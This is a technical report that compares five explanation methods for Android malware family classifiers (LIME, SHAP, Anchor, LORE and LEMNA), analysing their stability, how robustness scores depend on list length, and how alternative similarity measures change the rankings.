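Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make LIME's copies by keeping a random selection of the features present in the input and switching off the rest. Fan and colleagues describe a version that sets some values at random, which would let absent features vary too. For each copy z, the classifier returns f(z), the probability that z belongs to the predicted family. LIME then looks for the linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

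Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², adding up over every copy z

The weight of a copy z is π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²), where d(x, z) is its distance from the original app x. A copy at distance σ counts 0.37 times as much as one identical to the app, and a copy at distance 2σ counts 0.02 times as much. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects k features with the Lasso, a kind of regression that sets the coefficients of weak features to zero. It then fits the model to those k features and reports their coefficients.

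LIME's only random step is choosing the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanations. Fan and colleagues agree with Ribeiro's group and suggest that the distance weighting explains LIME's relatively good stability and effectiveness.

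The weighting alone does not explain why LIME has both the highest S and the highest D. One possible reason is that LIME draws on the same small set of prominent features for many apps. Fan and colleagues do not propose this, but they remark that LIME keeps reporting SMS features because so many families send messages. Some of their results for the simpler task of telling malicious apps from benign ones also suggest this. They altered the features in each explanation and recorded which ones had to be altered to change the label. On the Genome collection, altering LIME's top five features changed the label for 71% of the malicious apps, and getSubscriberId was among the features needed in all of those cases. On RmvDroid, READ_PHONE_STATE was among the features needed for 97% of the malicious apps with LIME, compared with 57% for LORE, 39% for LEMNA and 30% for Anchor. These percentages also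 depend on how often each explainer's features change the label at all, so they somewhat exaggerate the differences.

LIME's design could produce such a pool if σ is large. Distant copies would then count nearly as much as close ones, so the linear model would describe how the classifier recognises fakeinst in general rather than how it classified one fakeinst app. Apps in the same family would get similar lists, which would raise S, and features that matter for many families would appear in many lists, which would raise D. But the pool cannot be common to all families, because LIME's D is only 0.061 for dowgin, which has 425 test apps, and 0.023 for fakedoc. Rerunning LIME with several values of σ would show whether S and D rise together. Fan and colleagues do not report the value they used or try others.

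### SHAP

SHAP also fits a linear model to altered copies but weights the copies differently. As Fan and colleagues explain, its weights come from game theory and make each coefficient equal to a Shapley value, a measure originally meant to divide a payout fairly among players. A feature's Shapley value is how much the classifier's output changes when the feature is added, averaged over the possible combinations of the other features.

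Suppose the classifier gives an app a 0.1 probability of being fakeinst if it has neither SEND_SMS nor sendTextMessage, 0.7 if it has either one, and 0.8 if it has both. Adding SEND_SMS first raises the probability by 0.6, and adding it second raises it by 0.1, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The value for sendTextMessage is the same. The two values add up to the whole increase of 0.7, a property called local accuracy.

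An exact SHAP calculation for 295 features would involve more than 10^88 combinations. SHAP took about 2 seconds per app on the 36 families, so the form that Fan and colleagues describe must use only a sample of them. The sampling is random, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found on credit data that this randomness can change which feature ranks first.

Fan and colleagues credit SHAP's game-theoretic properties for its high stability and effectiveness, but don't explain why its S is only 0.452. The example suggests a reason. If an app requests SEND_SMS but never calls sendTextMessage, the value for SEND_SMS is 0.6 rather than 0.35, because none of the credit goes to sendTextMessage. Two apps in one family could therefore have different top features even though the classifier treats the permission the same way in both. But LIME's coefficients can also depend on the rest of the app, so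 this explains at most part of the gap between SHAP and LIME.

### Anchor

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule that is enough to keep the label the same whatever the other features are. The app must meet every condition in the rule A, and the rule must satisfy

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A) ≥ τ

The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. For tabular data, Anchor estimates the precision by drawing rows from a dataset, overwriting the features named in the rule with the app's values, and counting how often the classifier returns the app's label.

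The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, Anchor samples more rows for the leading candidates until it has identified the best ones with reasonable confidence, and keeps the top ten. Among the rules that reach the required precision, it returns the one with the greatest coverage, the share of inputs a rule applies to. Its guarantee covers the rule's precision, not the choice of features. With the settings in *Anchors*, a candidate can be up to 0.1 less precise than the best one and still count as good enough. If several conditions are about equally useful, which one enters the rule can depend on the rows Anchor happens to sample.

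Fan and colleagues suggest that Anchor does poorly because its rules are very specific and apply to few apps, so they miss features with a less obvious influence. Narrow rules would lower both S and D. Two apps can share a rule only if both meet all its conditions, and this becomes less likely as the rule gets longer, whether the apps are in the same family or different ones. Anchor's S of 0.340 and D of 0.069 fit this pattern.

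Ribeiro and colleagues warned that rules become overly specific for rare classes and for inputs close to the boundary between classes. Family identification involves both. About 18% of the FalDroid test apps are fakeinst, so an empty rule for a fakeinst app would have a precision of roughly 0.18, and the conditions must raise this to 0.95. For steek, with 10 of the 4,213 test apps, they must raise it from about 0.002. The published rule lengths fit the warning:

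- On FalDroid, Anchor's rules averaged 2.9 conditions when the classifier only had to separate malicious from benign apps, but 14.3 when it had to name the family.
- Across the five collections, rules for families get longer as the classifier gets less accurate, from 6.7 conditions on Genome to 17.8 on RmvDroid. A less accurate classifier probably has more apps near its boundaries.

The results for individual families also fit this explanation. Anchor's S averages 0.140 in the 12 FalDroid families with at most 25 test apps, compared with 0.355 in the 11 families with more than 100. SHAP averages 0.676 in the small families and 0.445 in the large ones, so Anchor's lower scores in small families are probably not because those families are more varied.

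Cutting 14 conditions down to five does not seem to explain the low S, because Fan and colleagues found that the score hardly changed as k increased. If two apps had the same 14 conditions in unrelated orders, their top fives would share only 1.8 conditions on average, for a similarity of 0.36, but the score would climb steeply with k.

### LORE

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, make LORE's copies with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding and selection. They generally use 1,000 copies. Half of these should keep the app's label and half should have a different one, and LORE breeds each half separately, starting from 500 duplicates of the app. In each of ten generations, it selects the fittest copies, swaps stretches of features between some pairs, and replaces some values at random. For the half that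 should keep the label, the fitness of a copy is

fitness(z) = [1 if f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x]

With yes-or-no features, d is the share of features that differ. A copy that differs from the app in one of 295 features and keeps the label has a fitness of 1.997. An exact duplicate has a fitness of 1, because of the last term. The search therefore favours copies that are nearly identical to the app. For the other half, the first term rewards a different label instead.

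LORE trains a decision tree to separate the two halves. The explanation is the series of conditions the app meets from the top of the tree to the bottom. Guidotti and colleagues designed the method for decisions with two possible outcomes. Fan and colleagues do not discuss how they extended it to 36 families, but the formula uses labels only to check whether two of them match.

The swaps and replacements are random, and Fan and colleagues think that the decision tree then magnifies the effect of this randomness. They report that two independent runs on the same model give considerably different results, though they publish no figures for this. Decision trees tend to be unstable in this way because each split uses the one feature that best separates the copies. If two features are nearly tied, a few different copies can change which one is used, and this changes the groups that every split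 further down has to divide.

Correlated features, which Fan and colleagues mention as another possible cause, make close ties more likely. If most copies with SEND_SMS also have sendTextMessage, the tree needs only one of them, and the choice is nearly arbitrary. LORE's rules have fewer than four conditions on average, so swapping one feature for the other changes more than a quarter of the explanation. This would lower S even if the classifier treated every app in the family alike.

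Unlike Anchor, LORE has about the same S in small families as in large ones, averaging 0.270 and 0.246 for the same two groups. This may be because LORE is designed so that half the copies should have the app's label, however rare that label is. The contrast makes it more plausible that Anchor struggles with small families because of how it samples.

Which of the two rule-based methods is more stable seems to depend on the data. Guidotti and colleagues ran each explainer ten times on the same inputs and models and found LORE more stable than Anchor on all three of their datasets, the reverse of the order on malware. They measured stability with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features two rules share divided by the number of distinct features across both. For a support-vector machine, LORE averaged 0.82 and Anchor 0.32 on German credit data, but on criminal-justice data they were almost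 level, at 0.71 and 0.70. The criminal-justice dataset has only 8 features, which leaves much less room for rules to differ than the 295 in the malware data.

### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, wanted an explainer for neural networks in security, where a single straight line may fit the classifier's behaviour badly even close to one input. LEMNA sets random features of the input to zero to make copies and then fits a mixture of M linear models:

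f(x) ≈ Σ w_m × (b_m · x + e_m), adding up over m = 1 to M

Here w_m is the weight of linear model m in the mixture, b_m is its list of coefficients, one per feature, and e_m is a random error. Fitting the mixture is harder than fitting one linear model, because LEMNA must also work out which copies belong to which model. It uses expectation-maximisation, which starts with a guess at all the values, assigns each copy to a linear model, refits every model to its copies, and repeats the last two steps until the values barely change. LEMNA then picks the linear model that best matches the classifier around the input and ranks the features by that model's coefficients.

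Fan and colleagues blame the random starting guess. Expectation-maximisation can settle on different lines from different starting points, so two runs on one app may produce different lists. LEMNA has the lowest S and D of the five explainers, as one would expect from lists with a large random component.

Two other parts of the design may contribute, although Fan and colleagues discuss neither. The first is the number of copies. On a classifier of malicious PDF files with 135 features, Guo and colleagues used 500 copies and six lines. The settings for the Android experiments are unknown, but if they were the same, each line for an Android app would have 295 coefficients and only about 83 copies on average, too few to determine the coefficients reliably.

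The other is a penalty called the fused lasso, which limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ. It suits sequences such as program code, where neighbouring bytes often belong together, and *Explaining DL*, the page with LEMNA's code, pairs it with classifiers that read sequences. An app's 295 features have no natural order, so a tight limit would push unrelated features towards the same coefficient, and small random differences would then decide the ranking. For the app whose five explanations appear near the start of this report, LEMNA's weights were close together. The fifth was 84% as large as the first, compared with 47% for LIME and 29% for SHAP. But that is only one app, and a user can loosen the limit, as Guo and colleagues did for the PDF files.

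### The stability experiment

The stability experiment provides the most direct evidence of how much each explainer varies. It compared explanations of the same app across four random forests of 98 to 101 trees. For each app, Fan and colleagues averaged the Dice coefficients of the six pairs of explanations, then averaged the results over all apps.

For family identification, LIME and SHAP had a stability of around 0.85. Anchor and LORE stayed below 0.6, and LEMNA averaged less than 0.4. At k = 10, LEMNA's explanations of one app under two of these forests shared fewer than three features. LIME was also the most stable explainer for malware detection on four of the five collections. On Drebin, LIME's stability rose with k and settled around 0.85 after k passed 7.

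The results on Genome were similar when every model had 100 trees and only the random seed used in training changed. Tests on other classifiers varied, for example, the number of neighbours from 8 to 11 or the number of training iterations of a neural network from 98 to 101. LIME and SHAP still did well, but they were much more stable on support-vector machines than on neural networks, possibly because the neural networks differed more from one another. Running each explainer repeatedly on one fixed model would remove this source of variation.

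The comparison between explainers is still informative because all five explained the same forests. The explainers also rank in the same order by stability as by robustness, except that LIME and SHAP are nearly tied on stability.

### How stability limits within-class similarity

An explainer that gives different lists for the same app can hardly give the same list for different apps. A short calculation makes this precise. Suppose that each run returns k features, and let p_j(x) be the probability that feature j is on the list for app x. The expected similarity between two independent runs on x is

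(1 / k) × Σ p_j(x)², adding up over every feature j

and the expected similarity between a run on x and a run on another app y is

(1 / k) × Σ p_j(x) × p_j(y), adding up over every feature j

The product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares. The similarity between x and y therefore cannot exceed, on average, the mean of their similarities to themselves. Over a whole class, the expected S is at most the explainer's average agreement with itself. For example, an explainer that picks five features at random from ten equally good ones has an average self-agreement of 0.5. The similarity between two apps in the family is also 0.5 if they share the same ten good features, and lower if they don't.

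The measured stabilities are a rough guide to this ceiling, though they probably understate it a little because the forests also differed. For Anchor, LORE and LEMNA, the ceiling is too low to allow an S close to LIME's. Their S values are below even that ceiling, but "below 0.6" is too imprecise to show how much of the shortfall is due to chance.

The ceiling also makes it hard to attribute all of LEMNA's results to its random starting values. LEMNA's S for the kuguo family is 0.564. If each run uses fresh random numbers, its self-agreement on those apps must be at least about that high, which is well above its average of less than 0.4. Whatever makes LEMNA erratic affects some families much more than others.

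A stable explainer can still have a low S. One that listed the first five of an app's features in alphabetical order would have a stability of 1, but its lists would be alike only for apps that shared those features. The same is true of SHAP to a lesser extent. Its stability of about 0.85 would allow a much higher S than its S of 0.452, so most of the shortfall comes from consistent differences between its explanations of different apps.

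LIME's S of 0.840 is almost as high as its stability allows, so its explanations of two different apps in a family are about as similar as its explanations of one app under two nearly identical forests. The comparison is approximate, because the S is for FalDroid at k = 5 while the stability summarises several collections and values of k. But it fits the idea that LIME describes how the classifier recognises a family more than how it treated a particular app.

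### Reducing sampling noise

The simplest way to reduce noise is to use more copies. Random error in an average typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many copies. This is practical for LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used to explain a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies in under 3 seconds on a laptop. It is much less practical for Anchor and LORE, which already took roughly two and three minutes per app on FalDroid.

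With weighted lists, a user can also run the explainer several times and average the weights before ranking the features. Anchor's rules have no weights to average, but its user can lower the tolerance below 0.1 so that the search takes more samples before choosing between similar conditions. For LEMNA, a standard remedy is to start expectation-maximisation from several random points and keep the solution that fits best. Fixing the random seed makes any of the explainers return the same list each time for the same app and model, but this only hides the noise, because a different seed could still give a different list.

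These remedies would not help every explainer equally. If SHAP's stability rose from 0.85 to 1 and S and D increased in the same proportion, its robustness score on FalDroid would rise from 0.354 to about 0.42, still far below LIME's 0.611. LEMNA and LORE have more to gain, but how much depends on how consistently the classifier uses the same features across a family.

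## How the score changes with the number of reported features

An explainer's robustness score can depend on k, the number of features the tester keeps from each explanation. As k rose from 1 to 20, LIME's score fell, and on the three other types of classifier it was good only when k was below 5. The scores of Anchor, LORE and LEMNA hardly changed. Fan and colleagues do not describe how SHAP's score changed with k.

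The length of a list affects the score even if the quality of the ranking stays the same, so we can't conclude from LIME's decline that its longer lists are unreliable, or from the flat curves that the other explainers are steady.

### Overlap by chance

Suppose an explainer picks k of the d features at random for every app. A given feature is on one app's list with probability k/d and on two apps' lists with probability (k/d)². Adding this up over all d features gives k²/d shared features on average, and dividing by k gives the expected similarity:

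expected similarity of two random lists = k / d

With 295 features, the overlap expected by chance is 0.017 at k = 5, 0.034 at k = 10 and 0.068 at k = 20. It is the same whether or not the two apps are in the same family, so it raises S and D equally and the score stays at 0.

At the other extreme, when k equals d, an explainer that can rank all the features includes every feature in every list. S and D are then both 1, so the score falls to 0, even for a perfect explainer.

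But 20 features is still far fewer than 295. With 36 classes of equal size, the best possible score at k = 20 is about 0.96. An explainer would reach it by giving every app in a class the same list and spreading the 36 × 20 = 720 places evenly over the 295 features, so that each feature appeared in the lists of two or three classes. Two classes would then share an average of only 0.9 features out of 20, so LIME's score falls for some other reason.

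### Running out of features specific to a class

This is most likely because the classifier recognises each family by a small number of features, so a longer list has to include others. As a simple model, suppose each class has m features of its own. The explainer always ranks these first, in the same order, and fills the rest of the list at random from the other d − m features.

The score is 1 as long as k is no larger than m. For a larger k, each of the other features gets onto an app's list with probability q = (k − m) / (d − m). Two apps in the same class always share the m features, and each of the others is on both lists with probability q²:

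shared features within a class = m + (d − m) × q²

For an app in class A and one in class B, each of A's own features is certain to be on the first list and is on the second with probability q. The same applies in reverse to B's own features. The remaining d − 2m features are on both lists with probability q²:

shared features between classes = 2 × m × q + (d − 2m) × q²

Subtracting the second number from the first leaves m × (1 − q)². Dividing by k gives the score:

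score = (m / k) × ((d − k) / (d − m))²

The squared term, which accounts for chance overlap, has little effect here. With m = 4 and d = 295, it falls only from 0.99 at k = 5 to 0.89 at k = 20, while m/k falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The score drops mainly because the same four features make up a smaller share of the list.

Instead of random filler, the explainer could add the same features in the same order to every app's list, whatever its class. S would then stay at 1, D would be (k − m) / k, and the score would be m/k. The table compares the two kinds of filler for m = 4.

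| k | S, random filler | D, random filler | Score, random filler | S, common filler | D, common filler | Score, common filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Random and common filler give nearly the same scores but cause an analyst quite different problems. The lower part of each list is noise if the filler is random, while common filler makes it perfectly consistent but uninformative about the family. Only S and D distinguish the two cases, and Fan and colleagues published them only for k = 5. LIME's D was 0.229 at that length, more than 13 times the value expected by chance, so at least some of the lower-ranked features in its lists are probably common to many families.

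Multiplying the score by k gives the number of extra features that two apps share because they are in the same class. For LIME at k = 5, this is 0.611 × 5, or about 3.1 features. If the sixth to tenth features added nothing, the score at k = 10 would be about 0.31, and if they added another 3.1, it would stay at 0.611. The score falls whenever the next feature on the list adds less than the average of those above it.

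A decline is therefore expected if an explainer ranks the most characteristic features first. The lower-ranked features may still be correct, but they distinguish a family less well. The result for the other classifiers fits this account if LIME found only three or four characteristic features per family, though the falling curve alone cannot confirm that.

### When a longer list raises the score

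The score can also rise with k. Suppose the explanations in every class start with the same two features, such as SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE, followed by four features specific to the class and then random features. At k = 2 all explanations are identical, so the score is 0. As the class-specific features enter the list, the score rises to 0.33 at k = 3, 0.60 at k = 5 and 0.67 at k = 6. It then falls to 0.39 at k = 10 and 0.18 at k = 20, almost the same values as in the model without shared features.

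This could easily happen with malware, because many families send text messages or read the phone's identity numbers. A tester who used only k = 2 would conclude that the explainer's lists could not distinguish families, although the next four features on those lists distinguish them perfectly.

An explainer that finds the right features but ranks them inconsistently also scores higher when k is larger. Suppose each class has 20 features of its own and the explainer lists them in random order. Two apps in the same class then share, on average, k/20 of their top k features, so the score rises from 0.25 at k = 5 to 1 at k = 20. The short lists differ only because there are many equally good features to choose from.

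### Why three of the curves are flat

LORE's curve is flat because its rules for malware families averaged only 3.2 to 4.1 conditions, depending on the collection, so increasing k soon adds no more conditions. At k = 20, comparing LORE with LIME means comparing rules of about four conditions with lists of 20 features.

This doesn't work for Anchor, whose rules for families averaged more than 13 conditions on four of the five collections. Raising k from 5 to 13 should therefore lengthen many of its explanations considerably. Fan and colleagues state elsewhere that most of Anchor's and LORE's rules have fewer than five conditions. That fits LORE, and it fits Anchor's rules for telling malicious apps from benign ones, which averaged 2.9 to 5.4 conditions, but it is hard to reconcile with Anchor's averages for families. If half its rules on FalDroid had four conditions, the other half would need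 nearly 25 on average to reach the overall average of 14.3. This is possible, but the paper does not report how the lengths varied.

If most of Anchor's rules are long, the flat curve means that the later conditions distinguish families about as well as the earlier ones. At k = 5 on FalDroid, two apps in the same family shared roughly 1.4 more conditions than two apps from different families. For the score to stay the same over a whole rule of 14.3 conditions, this difference would have to grow to about 3.9. This may happen because a condition's position in the rule has little to do with how typical it is of the family, since Anchor's random sampling can decide which of several similar conditions enters first. The typical conditions could then be spread along the rule, and a larger k would include more of them.

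LEMNA's curve needs a similar explanation, because LEMNA returns as many features as the user asks for. Its score of 0.144 at k = 5 corresponds to 0.7 extra shared features within a family, and keeping that score up to k = 20 would require about 2.9 extra shared features. LEMNA's rankings are erratic, so features that matter for a family may often rank below the top five. A longer list recovers some of them, which raises the score, but it also adds filler, which lowers it, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. This is a guess, but a tester could check it by averaging LEMNA's weights over many runs before ranking the features. If it is right, averaging should raise LEMNA's score at small k, and the score should then fall as k grows, like LIME's.

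### Whether LIME changes its method as k grows

LIME's list of five features may not be the first half of its list of ten, although the calculations so far have assumed that it is. Fan and colleagues write that they varied k from 1 to 20 for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA and obtained the corresponding results, which suggests they requested a new list for each k rather than shortening one list of 20.

According to the documentation for LIME's software package, the default way of selecting features depends on how many the user requests:

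- For six or fewer, LIME uses forward selection. It starts with no features and adds them to the linear model one at a time.
- For seven or more, it fits the linear model to all the features at once and keeps those with the highest weights.

The two methods can disagree when features are correlated. Like LORE's decision tree, forward selection may pick only one of two correlated features, such as SEND_SMS and sendTextMessage. A model fitted to all the features may split the weight between them, so both could be reported or both left out. Going from six features to seven can therefore change more than one of the reported features.

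Lightrun's *Changing the num_features parameter in explain_instance gives very different results* reproduces a complaint from a LIME user who expected a list of ten features to include the five from an earlier list. The two lists shared no features, and all ten features in the longer one had a weight of zero. Another user reported orderly lists when asking for fewer than seven features and zero weights when asking for 7 to 20. These are only two anecdotes, and a separate fault may have caused so many zero weights, but LIME's default method also changes at seven features.

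It is unclear whether this affected the malware results, because Fan and colleagues do not report which feature-selection setting they used. They say that LIME calculates its weights with the Lasso, which the package offers as a separate option for selecting features. If they used the default, part of the change in LIME's score between k = 6 and k = 7 could come from the switch in method. The switch cannot explain why LIME did well only below k = 5 on the other classifiers, since the default uses the same method for 4, 5 and 6 features.

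A tester can avoid the problem by using one selection method for all values of k, or by requesting the longest list once and shortening it for each smaller k. The scores then come from lists that differ only in length.

### What short lists leave out

LIME scores best on robustness when its lists are very short, but a short list can omit features that the decision depends on. Fan and colleagues tested for such omissions by measuring effectiveness.

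For each app x, the tester takes the top k features and changes their values in the feature vector. A 1 becomes a 0, and presumably a 0 becomes a 1. The tester then runs the classifier on the altered vector x*:

eff(x) = 1 if f(x*) ≠ f(x), and 0 otherwise

Here f(x) is the predicted label. The explainer's effectiveness is the average of eff(x) over the test set, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Unlike the robustness score, effectiveness is measured on each app separately and requires new predictions from the classifier.

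Effectiveness rose with k for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, but levelled off from k = 5 for Anchor and LORE. LIME did best overall, and Fan and colleagues report that altering its features changed nearly all the labels. This cannot hold for every collection at every k, since only 71% of the labels changed for malicious apps on Genome at k = 5.

For identifying families, the explainers ranked in the same order as on robustness: LIME, SHAP, Anchor, LORE, LEMNA. For detecting malware, LORE ranked second, ahead of Anchor and SHAP.

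The SHAP example with SEND_SMS and sendTextMessage also shows why a classifier's decision can stay the same without its most important feature. If an app has both features, removing SEND_SMS lowers its probability of being fakeinst only from 0.8 to 0.7, so the label probably doesn't change. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.1 and changes the label. An explanation with k = 1 would score 0 on effectiveness for this app, even though it includes a feature that the classifier uses.

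Increasing k makes LIME's explanations more effective but lowers its robustness score, so users have to trade one against the other. LEMNA's users do not face this trade-off, because its effectiveness rises with k while its robustness score barely changes. For LORE, increasing k beyond about 5 makes little difference to either.

Altering more features tends to change more labels even if the features are poorly chosen, so an explainer that picked features at random would probably also become more effective as k increased. Fan and colleagues do not report how often the label changes when k random features are altered in each app. Without this baseline, the ranking of the explainers at a given k is more informative than the rise of any one curve.

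How a feature is altered also matters. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, criticise tests that remove features by setting them to a reference value, because they favour features whose values are far from the reference. If the reference is black, for instance, removing a bright part of an image changes it a lot, while removing a black dog changes almost nothing. Switching yes-or-no features in both directions avoids this bias, since every change is the same size. But it can produce combinations that no real app would have, and the classifier's output on those may mean little.

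Hsieh and colleagues instead look for the smallest change to the reported features that alters the prediction. The smaller this change, the better the explanation. They also hold the reported features fixed and look for the smallest change to the other features that alters the prediction, which should be large if the explanation is complete. For malware, the size of a change could be the number of entries switched. The second test would complement effectiveness, which measures whether the decision depends on the reported features but not whether those features are enough to sustain it.

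### Choosing and reporting k

It is reasonable to choose k based on how many features people will read. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked at the top 5 to 10, and LIME's package for tabular data reports 10 by default. A k of 5 is at the bottom of that range and half the default. Since LIME's score fell as k increased, its score of 0.611 at k = 5 probably overstates the robustness of the lists that many users see.

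Other researchers adjust the length to the input. *Let's Agree to Disagree*, a 2024 study of explanations for text summarisation, starts at k = 2 and allows larger values for longer articles. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, represent program code as a graph and report a percentage of its nodes, so longer functions get longer explanations. For Android apps, a tester could report a percentage of the features that each app contains, since a percentage of all 295 features would be the same number for every app. The lists would then differ in length, which by itself lowers their Dice similarity.

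A tester could also choose k by effectiveness, altering features one at a time in order of rank to find the smallest k at which an explainer's features change, say, 90% of the labels. The value of k would differ between explainers, but comparing robustness at equal effectiveness seems fairer than comparing it at equal length, because an explainer can gain an advantage from a short list that leaves out half of what the classifier relied on.

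The tester should choose k before calculating the scores, whatever the basis for the choice. Someone who tries 20 values and publishes only the best result could make LIME look better by using a short list, or make an erratic explainer look better by using a long one.

Publishing the whole curve is safer still. Hsieh and colleagues let the user choose k, but plot their own measures over a range of values and summarise each curve by the area under it. The area is convenient for ranking explainers, but it depends on the range and can hide where two curves differ. For the models above with four class-specific features and random filler, the average height of the curve between k = 1 and k = 20 is 0.48 without shared top features and 0.34 with two of them. Yet from k = 6 onwards the two scores differ by at most 0.01, so a user who always reads ten features would have no reason to prefer one explainer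 to the other.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) is a good example of reporting a score by explanation length. It studies features extracted from inside a language model and reports its score for eight values of k, the number of features, from 6 to 20. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so changes in the score cannot come from switching to unrelated features. In one setting, the score was 0.26 at k = 6, 0.66 at k = 10, 0.58 at k = 14 and 0.79 at k = 20. The paper treats these as results for different explanations, not as estimates of one true value, and the same reasoning applies to the robustness score.

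A robustness curve is most useful when it plots S and D separately and shows effectiveness for the same values of k. For rules, the tester should also report how many conditions remain after the cut, since a rule may have fewer than k. The chance level k/d helps readers interpret S and D, because part of any increase in them as k grows comes from chance overlap. Some similarity measures correct for chance directly.

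Measures respond differently to k, which matters when a study reports several of them at one length. Hu and colleagues, for example, count an explanation of a software flaw as correct if it includes any line that the developers changed to fix the flaw. If longer explanations contain the shorter ones, this accuracy cannot fall as k grows. They also divide the number of relevant lines in the explanation by the number of lines that are in the explanation, relevant, or both. Adding irrelevant lines lowers this second measure, so it better indicates when an explanation has become too long.

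Another option is to compare all the features, as two measures in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) do, so that no k is needed. LIME and SHAP can supply the full rankings this requires, but LORE and Anchor cannot. Even with full rankings, the order of the 200th and 201st features is unlikely to matter to an analyst.

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) uses a measure that gives lower ranks less weight without ignoring them. For film reviews averaging 230 words or word fragments, it puts 90% of the weight on the top five features. For descriptions of symptoms averaging 29 words or fragments, it puts 95% on the top three, and for still shorter texts, 95% on the top two. A feature that slips from fifth to sixth place then lowers the similarity slightly instead of dropping out of the comparison. The user still has to decide how quickly the weights fall,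 much as they would have to choose k, but the result depends less on exactly where the list ends.

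## How the similarity measure and the averaging change the ranking

Fan and colleagues subtract D from S, give every app equal weight, and compare explanations with the Dice coefficient. Each of these choices has reasonable alternatives. LIME stays first under most of them, but one puts LEMNA, originally the lowest scorer, at the top.

### Other ways to combine S and D

The table shows three alternatives for the 36 families at k = 5. The S − D column contains Fan and colleagues' published scores. The other columns are new calculations from their figures.

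| Explainer | S − D | S / D | (S − D) / (1 − D) | S − D, families weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.611 | 3.7 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.354 | 4.6 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Anchor | 0.271 | 4.9 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| LORE | 0.154 | 2.7 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| LEMNA | 0.144 | 5.1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The ratio S / D measures how specific the overlap between explanations is to a family. LEMNA ranks first because two of its explanations share on average about 0.9 features if the apps have the same label and 0.2 if they don't. For LIME, the averages are 4.2 and 1.1, so the difference is much larger but the ratio is smaller.

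The drawback of the ratio is that it doesn't measure how much the explanations share. An explainer with an S of 0.05 and a D of 0.005 would have a ratio of 10, although most pairs of its explanations for one family would have nothing in common.

Ratios are also unstable when D is close to 0. If S / D is calculated for each of the 36 families and then averaged, LIME leads with 7.2, SHAP is second with 5.5, and LEMNA drops to third with 4.3. But LIME's lead comes from steek, a family with 10 test apps, where LIME's D of 0.011 produces a ratio of about 76. Without steek, SHAP is slightly ahead of LIME, at 5.4 to 5.2.

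Dividing S − D by 1 − D shows how far the within-class similarity S is along the way from the between-class similarity D to complete agreement. This ratio resembles the silhouette score, a common measure of how well clusters are separated. The silhouette of a point is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from its own cluster and b is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. If distance is 1 minus similarity, and b covers all the other classes together, the formula becomes (S − D) / (1 − D) whenever S is larger than D.

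The ranking stays the same, but LIME's lead over SHAP grows from 0.26 to 0.40 because a high D lowers its score less. An explainer with an S of 1 gets the maximum score for any D below 1. In the earlier model with four class-specific features and k = 20, random filler and common filler had robustness scores of 0.18 and 0.20. With this version, they would have scores of 0.19 and 1. This separates the two kinds of filler, but it gives a perfect score to lists in which 16 of the 20 features are the same for every family.

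A true silhouette would also reveal a problem that pooling the other classes can hide. Suppose 36 families have equal numbers of apps, and one family's explanations are identical to those of one other family but share nothing with the rest. The family's D would be only about 0.03, so its robustness score would be 0.97. Its silhouette would be 0, because the explanations cannot separate it from its nearest neighbour. Calculating silhouettes for the malware data would require the similarity between each pair of families, which Fan and colleagues did not publish.

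Weighting families equally gives the expected score for a random family rather than a random app. This suits an analyst whose future cases may come from a different mix of families. With this weighting, LIME's lead over SHAP halves to 0.13 because SHAP does well in many small families. Anchor does badly in those families, and its lead over LORE falls from 0.12 to 0.03.

Giving every family the same weight makes noisy results count for more. The 7 test apps in droidsheep form 21 pairs, while the 752 in fakeinst form over 280,000. The equal weighting is also incomplete, because each family's D is still an average over individual apps. For a small family, D mostly measures the overlap with large families such as fakeinst and plankton.

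### What the Dice coefficient leaves out

The Dice coefficient does not depend on the order of the features or the size of their weights. However, Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners consider two explanations to disagree when they have the same top features in a different order.

Signs matter when comparing explanations, because a measure of top-k overlap that ignores them counts a feature as a match even if it supports the label in one explanation and opposes it in the other. *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera, 2022) criticises an existing measure for this reason.

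For rules, the equivalent problem is whether a condition requires a feature to be present or absent. Consider these two rules:

- The app requests SEND_SMS and lacks PACKAGE_ADDED.
- The app lacks SEND_SMS and has PACKAGE_ADDED.

Two rules can use the same two features but require different values for each, so that no app can satisfy both rules. If the tester compares only the names of the features, the Dice coefficient is 2 × 2 / (2 + 2) = 1, the same as for identical rules. If a match also requires the same value, the coefficient is 0.

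For rules, Fan and colleagues required matching features to have the same value, as their golddream example showed. Weighted lists can be ambiguous in the same way, since SEND_SMS may be on a list because the app requests it or because it does not. A tester can avoid this by recording "SEND_SMS = 1" and "SEND_SMS = 0" as different features.

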